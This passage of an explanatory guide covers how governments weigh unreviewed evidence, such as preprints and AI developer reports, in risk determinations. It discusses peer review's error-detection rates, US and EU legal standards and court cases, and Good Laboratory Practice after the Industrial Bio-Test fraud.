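# Evidence standards for government risk determinations that rely on unreviewed material

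## What a risk determination rests on, and what peer review shows

A risk determination is an official finding that a product, substance or system does or does not pose a stated risk, and it serves as the basis for legal or policy action. For example, a food regulator may find an additive unsafe at the doses people eat, and the ban that follows depends on that finding. Governments make such findings about chemicals, aircraft, reactors and now AI models. They often have to do so before independent scientists have examined the evidence, or while the best evidence is in the files of the company that sells the product.

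Peer review is critique of a draft by qualified specialists who did not produce it. The most familiar form is a journal sending a toxicology paper to two outside toxicologists before deciding whether to publish it. Unreviewed evidence means studies, data or reports that no independent specialists have examined before the government uses them. The usual example is a preprint, a paper that its authors post online without waiting for a journal. Stakeholder review is review by parties with an interest in the outcome, such as the companies and campaign groups that file comments on a proposed rule. Although some of these parties know the subject very well, the US Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), which sets review rules for federal agencies, does not accept a comment period as peer review because it does not ensure that qualified and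 impartial specialists will take part.

A developer report is a document in which an AI company describes its own tests of a model and the risks it infers from them. For example, a company might release a model with a report on how much the model helped novices plan how to make a pathogen, and conclude that it added little to what they could find online. An ability that could enable severe harm, such as helping people make pathogens, is a dangerous capability. The report is unreviewed evidence unless outside specialists have examined it, and the company that wrote it has a stake in the conclusion.

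### Three questions that people run together

People arguing over unreviewed material tend to mix up whether an official may consider it, how reliable it is, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough to act on.

The law determines whether an official may consider unreviewed material. Its reliability is a scientific question that depends on how the researchers did the work. Whether the evidence as a whole is enough to justify action also depends on the threshold for action, which is the probability of serious risk above which the government should act. Setting that threshold is a policy choice. The Office of Management and Budget makes the same distinction between science and policy when it tells agencies not to ask peer reviewers how much uncertainty is acceptable.

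Suppose a university group posts a preprint reporting that a chatbot helped twelve volunteers plan a dangerous experiment. A company lawyer replies that the agency cannot use the study because no journal has accepted it. The lawyer is treating a doubt about reliability as a rule about what officials may consider, and whether such a rule exists depends on the statute. The study may well be weak, since twelve people is a small sample. It could still justify a modest step, such as requiring the developer to run a larger test, even if it is far too weak to justify a ban. It would also be a mistake to assume that a paper in a leading journal obliges anyone to act.

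Peer review bears directly on reliability. How much it adds there is something researchers have measured.

### What journal reviewers check, and what they miss

Reviewers typically judge, mostly by reading the paper, whether its hypotheses are clear, its design and methods suit them, its data collection was sound and its conclusions follow from the analysis. According to the same federal bulletin, journals often give reviewers no access to the underlying data or models. Without that access, a reviewer can object to the choice of a statistical test but cannot tell whether it was run correctly.

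The effects of this arrangement appear when researchers try to redo published analyses. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* summarises a project in which researchers looked for the data behind 600 published papers in the social and behavioural sciences and found them available for 24%. They then reran the analysis for 143 papers, matching the published result precisely in 54% of cases and at least approximately in 74%. Where the original authors had shared both data and code, the precise matches rose to 77%. Authors who share may simply be more careful, so sharing itself may not explain the gap. Even so, an official may find a preprint with open data and code easier to trust than a journal article without them, because someone can check it. The problem also occurs outside social science. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026),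 a survey of research on automated science, cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of 26%.

Fraud is harder still for a reader to detect, since a competent fabricator writes a plausible manuscript. *Peer Review*, a 2012 overview of journal practice, calls the process inept at identifying fraudulent papers and gives the case of Hwang Woo-suk, who published two fraudulent stem-cell papers in *Science*. But some warning signs are visible in the text. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, researchers who did not know which reports had been retracted searched 100 published trial reports for statements that contradicted each other mathematically or logically. They found 479 contradictions, 348 of them in the 50 retracted reports. The median was four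 per retracted report and zero per unretracted report. Anyone could have found these contradictions by reading the published reports patiently and checking the arithmetic, which is encouraging for an agency that has to examine a study on its own.

The most direct measurements of peer review come from experiments in which researchers plant errors in a manuscript and count how many the reviewers find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did this with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent everyone the same three papers in turn, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error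 they caught most often was a biased procedure for assigning patients to treatments, a very serious flaw in a trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

So a single reviewer catches roughly three major errors in ten. Journals use more than one reviewer, and if three each had an independent 30% chance of spotting any given error, together they would find about two-thirds. Real panels of similar people will usually do worse, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Training barely improves detection. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) covered ten trials, one of which compared error detection by trained reviewers with ordinary practice. Out of nine errors, trained reviewers found 3.25 on average and untrained ones 2.7. Cochrane, a network that compiles reviews of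 health research, rates that evidence as low in certainty.

Software now does some of this work and can be tested the same way. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI configurations, two of them commercial review tools. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. In one paper, the deleted passage included the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Litvak did not count false alarms.

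Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, placed 357 errors, graded from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They had twelve AI systems review the altered papers and clean copies. The best system found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning, and most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%. Given the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points.

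These figures are not directly comparable with the three in ten for human reviewers, because the papers and errors were different and the experimenter decides how hard the errors are to find. Litvak's first batch was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, and the final set took several attempts to create. The finding about omissions matters more for risk determinations, because a reader of a developer report sees only the tests the company chose to describe. If the company leaves out a test that went badly, the report has the kind of gap that all of these systems sometimes missed.

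Peer review is still useful. Catching three major errors is better than catching none, and reviewers also push authors to admit limits and fill in missing detail. But an official can learn more about a study by looking at its data than by knowing it was peer reviewed, and a lack of peer review is a reason to check the work rather than discard it.

### Why evidence about AI so often arrives unreviewed

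Part of the reason is speed. Litvak tested some systems in March 2026 and others in June. When the paper, a short one for a workshop, appeared in November, it already carried a warning that model upgrades had made the ranking less important than the general pattern. A journal that took a year to publish it would have printed a comparison of products that many users had stopped using.

A deeper problem is that outside researchers mostly reach a commercial model through an interface that the developer controls. Several of the model names in Litvak's study were labels that providers keep when they update the model behind them, and the two commercial review tools displayed no version number, so only the date of a run identifies what Litvak tested. A reviewer repeating the work months later could not be sure of testing the same system. A finding about a dangerous capability would be most useful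 before release, when outsiders have no access unless the developer grants it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on how AI firms concentrate control over data and computing power, and on how far regulators depend on expertise that the regulated firms are best placed to supply.

Confidentiality also makes peer review harder. Companies guard training data and model internals as trade secrets. A full account of a test on biological weapons could itself be dangerous, yet a reviewer needs to see the questions and the model's answers to judge the scoring. Both reasons for secrecy can be genuine, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company. Ordinary journal review handles neither kind of secrecy well because its purpose is to publish work.

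### What reaches US agencies

Tran and colleagues have also counted how much of this material enters the official process. Their November 2026 study covers public comments on AI submitted to US federal agencies. An agency that proposes a rule or asks for information opens a docket, a public file to which anyone may submit a comment. The researchers found 40 dockets across ten agencies that dealt closely with AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed submissions under two pages, mass-campaign duplicates and unusable files.

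To find the citations, they converted each comment to plain text and gave it to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 documents they had marked up by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the type, and 80% to 82% of what it returned was correct. The team then sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites, and looked up whether each research article had passed peer review by the day the comment was submitted. In a hand check of 180 papers, the peer-review status was correct 94% of the time.

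Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research (1,867 of 4,451), which the paper describes as a nearly even split. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and that share should grow as the recent ones complete peer review.

However, research articles were a minority of the sources people cited. More than half of the 26,540 sources were websites, a category that includes news stories and company blog posts but also technical reports. By these counts, only about a tenth of the sources were articles that had already passed peer review. Many of the rest, such as statutes, would never be submitted to a journal. Still, an agency that relied only on peer-reviewed work would set aside most of the evidence in its own dockets.

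Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, which is a common worry. Among comments of equal length, those from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and about eight times as many citations to research. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, but no more research than the businesses they often represent. The share of preprints ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups, but this gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for comment length and the habits of individual organisations.

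Self-citation is more concerning. Over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 organisations from business, civil society, universities and trade associations produced 55% of these citations. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations of their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 business citations, and the paper presents it as a lead for further study. If the difference holds up, the evidence companies supply about themselves is also the least likely to have been independently reviewed.

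The study cannot show what commenters used a citation to argue or what the websites contained. It also cannot show whether any of this material influenced an agency, since many of the dockets have not yet produced a regulation. It excludes private meetings and lobbying, where companies may well supply more than they do in writing.

### The order of work

An official with such a mixture of evidence needs to start from the legal standard, which determines what the finding must establish and which material may count towards it. The official then needs to test each unreviewed study on its own methods and data, and decide how far to trust evidence that only interested parties have reviewed. If important questions remain open, the agency can set up a staged panel, in which experts review the evidence in successive rounds, each with its own task, reviewers and written output. A developer report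 needs a close reading to establish what the company tested and how hard it tried, followed by a separate check against evidence the company does not control. The official can then weigh everything together, counting each item according to its quality and relevance, and compare the result with the threshold for action. If the decision cannot wait for the reviewers to finish, the official has to act on the available evidence and keep a record of that evidence and the reasons for the decision, so that a court or a successor can later examine them.

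## Identify the legal standard the finding must meet

An official should start with the statute that authorises the finding, because only some statutes mention peer review. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use the "best available, peer reviewed science and supporting studies" when it acts on scientific grounds, according to *Peer Review*, the Congressional Research Service's 2005 history of federal review rules. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which governs industrial chemicals, also calls for the best available science, but it makes peer review only one of several factors the EPA must consider. The agency therefore has more room to use an unreviewed study when it regulates a solvent than when it sets a limit for tap water.

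After the statute come the rules that apply across the government, and then the standard a court will use if someone challenges the finding.

### When a US agency must arrange peer review

The government-wide rules rest on the Information Quality Act of 2000, a short provision in a spending law. Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance on the quality of the information agencies publish, and told agencies to let affected people ask for corrections. OMB's first guidelines, in 2002, only encouraged peer review. Its 2005 bulletin required it for important scientific information. According to the Congressional Research Service, an earlier draft of the bulletin received nearly 200 comments, some from people who feared that an OMB-run system would be open to political manipulation or control by regulated companies. The final version leaves agencies considerable discretion.

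The duty depends on dissemination, which the Office of Management and Budget defines as distribution to the public that an agency initiates or sponsors. Sharing a document inside the government does not count, and neither does releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act. The bulletin does not cover a study that a company or university sends to an agency until the agency publishes the study's content as the basis for its own factual finding, and then only if that publication is influential.

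Suppose an AI developer sends an agency a report concluding that its new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. Officials can read the report, question the company and brief other departments without peer review. But if the agency publishes a finding that the model poses no such risk and cites the report as its basis, it must arrange peer review or identify an exemption.

Scientific information is "influential" if the agency can reasonably determine that it will have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private-sector decisions. Information can have this impact without any regulation, because a government's description of a technology can affect whether the technology is commercially viable.

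An evaluation of a body of knowledge, such as a risk assessment, falls into the stricter "highly influential" category if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any one year, or if it is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies. An official finding on a dangerous capability would probably meet the second test, even if nobody could estimate its impact in dollars.

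For influential information, an agency may choose a fairly light form of review, such as letters from a few experts. It must check them for conflicts of interest and publish their names and their report, along with the charge if there was one. For a highly influential assessment the agency must also:

- exclude its own scientists, with rare exceptions, and avoid using the same reviewers repeatedly
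- give reviewers enough information to understand the data, methods and assumptions behind the main conclusions
- let the public comment on the draft and speak to the reviewers, where that is feasible
- publish a written response explaining where it agrees or disagrees with the reviewers and what it has done about their points.

An agency that uses either kind of information to support a regulation must put a certificate of compliance in the record. It need not repeat an adequate review, and it can generally presume that the main findings of National Academy of Sciences reports have been adequately reviewed. It cannot presume this of a journal article because, according to OMB, the rigour of review varies widely between journals, and a journal's reviewers may never have considered the question the agency needs answered.

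Several exemptions from peer review matter for urgent or secret work. An agency can publish a health or safety finding without peer review if it determines that the finding is time-sensitive. OMB's example is a finding based mainly on a recent clinical trial whose design passed peer review before the trial began but whose results have not yet been reviewed. National security and foreign affairs information is exempt where review would interfere with secrecy or speed. Individual licences and approvals are also exempt, unless the agency decides that review is practical and that the science is novel or likely to set a precedent. The head of an agency can also waive or postpone review for a compelling reason, but a postponed review must follow as soon as practicable.

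An exemption covers only the publication for which the agency claimed it. If the EPA relied on an unreviewed study to decide one company's permit and later published the same study to support a general rule, it would need to have the study reviewed then.

Nobody can sue to enforce the bulletin, because OMB wrote it as a tool of internal management, but opponents of a rule still cite it. In a comment on a rule that OMB itself had proposed, the advocacy group WHN (2026) argued that the rule's factual claims needed independent peer review under OMB's own bulletin, and that unsupported claims would be arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act. A court can hear the second argument. The proposed *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (congress.wiki, 2025) would have OMB revise its guidance within a year and make agencies place the critical factual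 material behind their rules in the public docket. The last action on the bill was in February 2026.

### The 2025 order on "Gold Standard Science"

In May 2025 President Trump added a second set of requirements with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order applies to any agency decision that uses science, including decisions the agency never publishes. Its nine tenets say that science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative and interdisciplinary, sceptical of its own findings and assumptions, structured so that hypotheses can be proved false, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest.

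The order has a rule for using evidence in decisions that is separate from the nine tenets. Federal employees must take a "weight of scientific evidence" approach, in which they weigh each relevant item by its quality and relevance and openly combine it with the rest before reaching a judgement. Their assessment must cover at least study design, fitness for purpose, replicability, peer review, and the transparency and reliability of the data. A lack of peer review therefore counts against a study without disqualifying it. Employees must also use the guidance on the tenets when they evaluate evidence. Applied as a checklist, the tenets would rule out nearly every developer report, because a company testing its own product has a conflict of interest. An official who relies on such a report would be wise to explain in writing which tenets it fails and why it is still useful.

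Employees must also document uncertainty, including how it carries through any model they use, and must be open about how likely their scenarios are. They may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the action. These rules could matter a great deal for dangerous capabilities, where the worst outcomes are often improbable and the reason to act is their severity. An agency worried about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe should give that figure and explain why the law allows it to act on such a risk. Its legal position would be weak if it presented the catastrophe as the expected result.

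The order also directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, subject to security and confidentiality rules. The data requirement covers only data an agency already has, so it does not require the agency to get a company's raw test results.

On matters of national security, homeland security, and foreign or military affairs, the order applies only as far as the head of the agency decides it should. A finding about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons could easily fall under this exception. In other fields, agencies can ask OMB to waive requirements for good cause. As with the bulletin, no outside party can enforce the order in court.

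The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025 that gave agencies 60 days to explain how they would implement each tenet of gold standard science and required yearly reports after that, according to *OSTP Issues Guidance for Executive Order on Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Seger, 2025). Some of the results are ordinary good practice. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services revised its scientific integrity policy in 2026 to support publishing raw data and code, registering study plans in advance and reporting null results (HHS, 2026).

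Other uses are harder to connect with the nine tenets. When the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped running the website climate.gov in June 2025, it sent visitors to another page with a banner citing the order. *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, from the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that the administration never explained which tenet the site had breached. The group also criticises the EPA's handling of formaldehyde. By its account, the agency used the peer-review record of its existing risk evaluation to justify a new risk calculation, then held that the new calculation did not need peer review.

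The most specific charge of selective use concerns vaccines. Daniel Jernigan, who resigned from a senior post at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in August 2025, told the Los Angeles Times that officials were demanding less evidence of vaccines' harms than of their benefits. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had replaced all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, and the new members largely abandoned its rules for weighing evidence. At their first meeting they heard an error-filled presentation on the preservative thimerosal that left out the many studies showing it is safe. The acting head of the CDC also delayed a study that had found a 55% reduction in hospitalisations among people vaccinated against COVID-19. He reportedly wanted to wait for a randomised trial, although researchers have long used the study's method to measure how well flu vaccines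 work.

White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration was "ensuring that political agendas and ideologies never again corrupt policymaking". He also said that scientists who had stayed silent during the pandemic and were only now complaining were deluded or partisan. His reply did not address the two vaccine examples. If the newspaper's account is right, the examples are a fair criticism of how officials applied the order, which does not rank randomised trials above other methods. An essay in Mother Jones, *The Problem With Trump Promoting "Gold Standard Science"* (2026), argues that the label encourages such a ranking even though the order does not require it. An agency can guard against this criticism by writing down what evidence it will accept before it knows what the studies found.

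### How US courts test a scientific finding

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A decision fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to its expertise. In that case, the highway safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags without considering whether to require airbags alone, and the Court found that omission enough to make the decision arbitrary.

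Some statutes set a different test, "substantial evidence", which means enough relevant evidence that a reasonable mind might accept it as adequate support for the conclusion. Restrictions on chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act must meet this test, as must decisions an agency makes after a formal hearing. Some courts have applied it more strictly than the other test, but others treat the two as the same when the only question is whether the facts support the decision. Neither test requires the agency to be right or its evidence to have been peer reviewed by a journal.

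Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what statutory terms such as "unreasonable risk" mean, but they still give agencies considerable leeway in deciding whether the evidence shows such a risk.

In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (2002), industry groups challenged air-quality limits partly because the EPA had not obtained and released the raw data behind the health studies it used. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to federal regulation, held that the Clean Air Act did not require the EPA to do this and agreed with the agency that a general requirement would be impractical. However, the studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, so the ruling gives much less support to an agency that relies on an unpublished company study whose data it has never seen.

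In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012), challengers contested the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. They argued that the agency had handed over its judgement to outside bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by relying on their assessments of the research. The court disagreed, holding that the EPA could draw much of its evidence from summaries of other people's studies because it had examined the evidence and made the decision itself. The court also rejected an objection to the EPA's failure to send the finding to its Science Advisory Board, because the challengers had not shown that the omission was important enough to affect the outcome.

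The 2012 ruling helps an agency that critically evaluates the outside work it uses. However, the assessments in that case had already gone through their own extensive review, unlike most developer reports. An agency that simply copied a company's conclusion into its finding would have trouble showing that it had made a judgement at all. Agencies that want outside advice must also comply with a separate law on advisory committees, which was the basis of the litigation over the Energy Department's 2025 climate panel.

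A statute that requires the "best available" science can oblige an agency to act on evidence that is still awaiting further review. In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), the same appeals court considered a drinking-water goal for chloroform. The EPA had concluded from the evidence that chloroform was probably harmless below a certain dose, but it set the goal at zero while it waited for advice from its Science Advisory Board. The court threw out the goal because the EPA had to act on the best evidence it had at the time, even if it expected a later review.

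An agency also cannot fill a gap in the evidence by assuming the worst, unless its statute allows that. The executive order cites a ruling on the North Atlantic right whale. The National Marine Fisheries Service had adopted a worst-case projection that it believed was "very likely" wrong. The appeals court overturned the agency's opinion in 2023 because the Endangered Species Act required a judgment about what was likely to happen to the whales, and the agency's search for the worst case had distorted its reading of the evidence. A different statute could permit more caution, so an official has to check how probable the harm must be under the statute that applies.

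### Precaution in the European Union

EU law is more openly cautious. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may restrict something that could cause serious harm before scientists have settled whether the danger is real. The leading judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), by what is now the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts.

Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. EU governments, acting through the Council, withdrew the drug's authorisation in 1998 because they feared resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. Their own scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded there was no immediate risk. Pfizer sued, claiming among other things that the Council had misjudged the risk and misapplied the precautionary principle. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according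 to a case summary by the United Nations Environment Programme.

According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment, the court held that authorities do not need conclusive evidence but cannot act on "mere conjecture". They need a scientific assessment of the risk, as thorough as the circumstances allow, and enough data to show that the concern has a real basis. The Council had gone against its own committee, and the court allowed this on condition that the Council gave reasons at a scientific level at least equal to the committee's opinion. In a parallel case brought by Alpharma, which made a different feed antibiotic, the court accepted that authorities could act without a committee opinion on the product, but only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity.

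An EU official can therefore act on unreviewed evidence, and even against expert advice, but needs a written scientific argument comparable in strength to the one it displaces. In court, judges look for a manifest error of assessment, a misuse of powers or a clear breach of the limits of the authority's discretion. They also check whether the authority considered all the relevant factors.

### How the titanium dioxide classification fell

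The last of these requirements decided the litigation over titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paints, medicines and toys. In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. After considering the proposal and comments from interested parties, the European Chemicals Agency's expert Committee for Risk Assessment agreed by consensus in 2017 on a lower category, suspected carcinogen (*CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission*, General Court of the European Union, 2022). The European Commission adopted that classification for powders containing at least 1% of particles 10 micrometres or less across. Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued.

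The case depended on a single experiment, the Heinrich study, in which rats that breathed the dust developed lung tumours. Enough of almost any fine dust can overwhelm a rat's lungs. The cells that clear away particles fill up, inflammation follows, and the resulting tumours may reveal little about the substance itself. The committee therefore had to check that the rats' lungs had not been excessively overloaded.

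It did so with a standard method, the Morrow calculation, which compares the volume of dust in the lungs with the volume that the clearing cells can hold. Researchers measure the dust by mass, so they have to convert:

volume = mass ÷ density

The committee used the density of individual titanium dioxide particles. But very small particles tend to stick together in clumps with gaps between the particles, so a clump is less dense than the solid material. If the clumps were half as dense, the same mass of dust would take up twice the volume, and lungs that seemed within the acceptable limit might be well beyond it.

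In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification for two reasons. First, it found that the committee had made a manifest error in treating the study as sufficiently reliable, and that the Commission had repeated the error by relying on the committee. Second, EU law allows this classification only for substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer, and the court attributed the tumours to the amount of dust in the lungs.

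France and the Commission appealed, arguing first that the Heinrich study had not been decisive, because the committee had weighed all the evidence together. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument. *Titanium dioxide* (2025), by the law firm Altius, explains that a weight-of-evidence approach allows one study to count for much more than the others. Here the other studies were supporting evidence, so a serious flaw in the assessment of the Heinrich study would invalidate the classification.

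The appellants' second argument was that the General Court had substituted its own scientific assessment for the committee's, and they were partly right. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), which summarises the judgment, states that the General Court exceeded its powers by ruling on whether the committee had chosen an appropriate density, a question that required scientific assessment. But the committee had failed to consider whether clumping affected the calculation, so it had not taken all the relevant factors into account. That failure was enough to justify the annulment, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025. It did not rule on the dispute about intrinsic properties because the outcome no longer depended on it.

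The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, calls the judgment contradictory and expects it to encourage more industry challenges. The criticism has some force, because a judge who faults experts for ignoring clumping must already believe that clumping matters, which is a scientific view. The court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, thought the General Court had merely disagreed with the experts' assessment, and she supported the appeal. Still, telling experts that they never dealt with a plausible objection to their number is different in practice from telling them the number is wrong. The committee could have dealt with the objection by recalculating with a lower density and explaining whether the result changed its view of the study.

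The Heinrich study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and a panel of specialists had then assessed it. The classification still failed in court because of a flaw in how the panel had used the study. The court did not find that titanium dioxide dust is safe. An agency that relies heavily on one study, reviewed or not, should identify the assumptions on which its conclusion depends and answer the main objections to each in its written reasons.

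The table lists the rules for the main types of decision, but a statute can change any of them. The export-control law, for example, excludes most ordinary court review for much national-security work.

| Type of decision | Review required beforehand | Standard in court |
|---|---|---|
| US: published scientific finding with a clear and substantial effect on policy or business | Peer review, in a form the agency chooses | Usually arbitrary and capricious, if the finding supports an action a court can review |
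| US: assessment that could have an impact above $500 million in a year, or that is novel, controversial or precedent-setting | Peer review by outside experts, with a public report and a written agency response | Usually arbitrary and capricious, on the same condition |
| US: restriction on a chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act | Peer review under the bulletin if the science is influential; the statute also requires the best available science | Substantial evidence |
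| US: urgent health or safety finding | None under the bulletin, if the agency determines that the finding is time-sensitive | Usually arbitrary and capricious |
| US: individual licence or approval | Usually none under the bulletin; the agency may require it for novel or precedent-setting science | Substantial evidence after a formal hearing, otherwise usually arbitrary and capricious |
| US: national-security finding | None under the bulletin where review would interfere with secrecy or speed; the 2025 order applies only if the agency head so decides | Depends on the statute; sometimes very limited |
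| EU: precautionary restriction | Scientific risk assessment, normally with an expert committee's opinion | Manifest error, misuse of powers or breach of the limits of discretion; conjecture is not enough |
| EU: classification of a hazardous chemical | Opinion of the Committee for Risk Assessment, after consultation | Manifest error, including failure to consider all relevant factors |

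## Test a single unreviewed study

Once officials know what a finding must establish, they can examine the studies that might support it. Six questions cover most of the problems with unreviewed studies, and they work just as well on published ones.

1. Who did the work, and who paid for it? A sponsor's interest does not make a result wrong, but it is a reason to press harder on the other five questions.
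2. Did the researchers fix a protocol, the written plan of the study, before they started? If they chose the main outcome after seeing the data, a chance result can look like a discovery.
3. Can someone else get the raw data and redo the analysis?
4. Has an inspector compared the report with the laboratory's own records?
5. Did the sponsor hand over every study it ran on the subject? One reassuring result means little if three worrying ones stayed in a drawer.
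6. Does the study answer the question the official has to decide? A test of one dose in adult rats may reveal very little about infants.

Skipping the third question can leave errors undetected for decades. The University of Washington's *Reassessing chlorpyrifos and children's health* describes a re-analysis of a study central to US regulation of the insecticide chlorpyrifos. The researchers found that the original analysis had left out data, which no one had noticed for nearly 50 years.

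Regulators have developed tools for some of these questions, the oldest of which came out of a fraud.

### Good Laboratory Practice and Industrial Bio-Test

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for planning, recording and archiving safety studies so that an inspector can reconstruct what the laboratory did. US regulators wrote the first version in the 1970s after finding serious misconduct at testing laboratories. The worst case was Industrial Bio-Test, an Illinois company that had run about 22,000 toxicology studies and did more than a third of the country's testing.

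In 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed inconsistent data in one of the company's studies and began to look at others. Staff had replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. According to a laboratory assistant, a manager made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats. A report on an antibacterial soap ingredient described a 24-month study, although many of the animals had taken part for much less time, and it understated how many had died. A reader could not have seen any of this in the finished reports.

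*Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) reports that the EPA told 235 companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and that the fraud put 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States in doubt. In the most widely quoted count, government auditors found 618 of 867 studies (71%) invalid. *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an article on the campaigning news site Common Dreams, attributes higher shares of over 80% and over 90% to the EPA.

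The EPA's reviewers started by checking each final report against the raw data. If the data supported the report, they then asked whether the study met the agency's testing guidelines. This was slow, and in 1982 the EPA told companies that it would no longer review studies they had chosen not to audit and would presume that those studies needed replacing. Other officials could use the same default when a sponsor will not open its records, treating the study as missing and asking for a new one.

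A court convicted three former Industrial Bio-Test officials in October 1983, and EPA (1983) announced its own GLP standards days later. Under GLP, a laboratory writes a protocol for each study, follows written procedures for dosing and measurement, and keeps all its raw data. A quality-assurance unit checks the work. *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* defends the system mainly on the grounds that regulators can audit the data and draw their own conclusions. GLP has also spread widely because it saves money, since participating countries accept each other's studies. *35 Years of GLP in Germany* (Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, 2026) reports that 45 countries took part in 2025.

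The records help only if somebody inspects them. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that the EPA inspected between 51 and 80 laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013, out of about 1,400 that tested pesticides. At that pace, an average laboratory would be inspected roughly every 17 to 27 years, compared with about every three years in Germany. Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, who work for the German GLP bureau, count the German inspections but do not report how many uncovered serious problems.

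Even regular inspection may miss misconduct. Gillam recounts in *Science shouldn't be for sale* that the German laboratory LPT had GLP certification when it was accused of doctoring data. LPT had run some of the glyphosate studies that companies submitted in Europe, although nobody has shown that those were false. Inspectors do sometimes catch problems. In May 2024, EPA stopped accepting studies from Palamur Biosciences, a laboratory in India, after an Indian government inspection pointed to possible falsification (EPA, 2024).

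### Good records do not make a good design

GLP deals with the fourth question and part of the second. It does not require a laboratory to choose a test that could detect the harm. Myers and colleagues raise this objection about bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen. US and European regulators had judged it safe at current exposures, relying mainly on a few industry GLP studies.

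One of those studies used a breed of rat so insensitive to oestrogen that it needed more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill to show effects. In two others, the researchers gave some animals a powerful synthetic oestrogen as a positive control, which should produce the effect if the test works, but it produced none. Even a well-documented experiment offers no reassurance about a weak oestrogen if it cannot detect a strong one. Assessors can check any negative result by asking what effects the test could have detected.

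Several of the paper's 36 authors had a stake too, because they had done the academic research they wanted regulators to use. They also trust journals more than the evidence supports. McCarty, Borgert and Mihaich (2012), in *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making*, reply that journal review was never meant to verify data, whereas GLP at least documents how the laboratory produced them. The three, who work for private consultancies, concede that neither system is enough to show that a study is sound. That seems right, since GLP makes it easier to find out whether the reported numbers are real, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge the design.

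Many regulators fold GLP into a rating that toxicologists at the chemical company BASF proposed in 1997. The Klimisch method, named after its lead author, puts each study in one of four categories:

- reliable without restriction
- reliable with restriction
- not reliable
- not assignable, usually because the report gives too little detail to judge.

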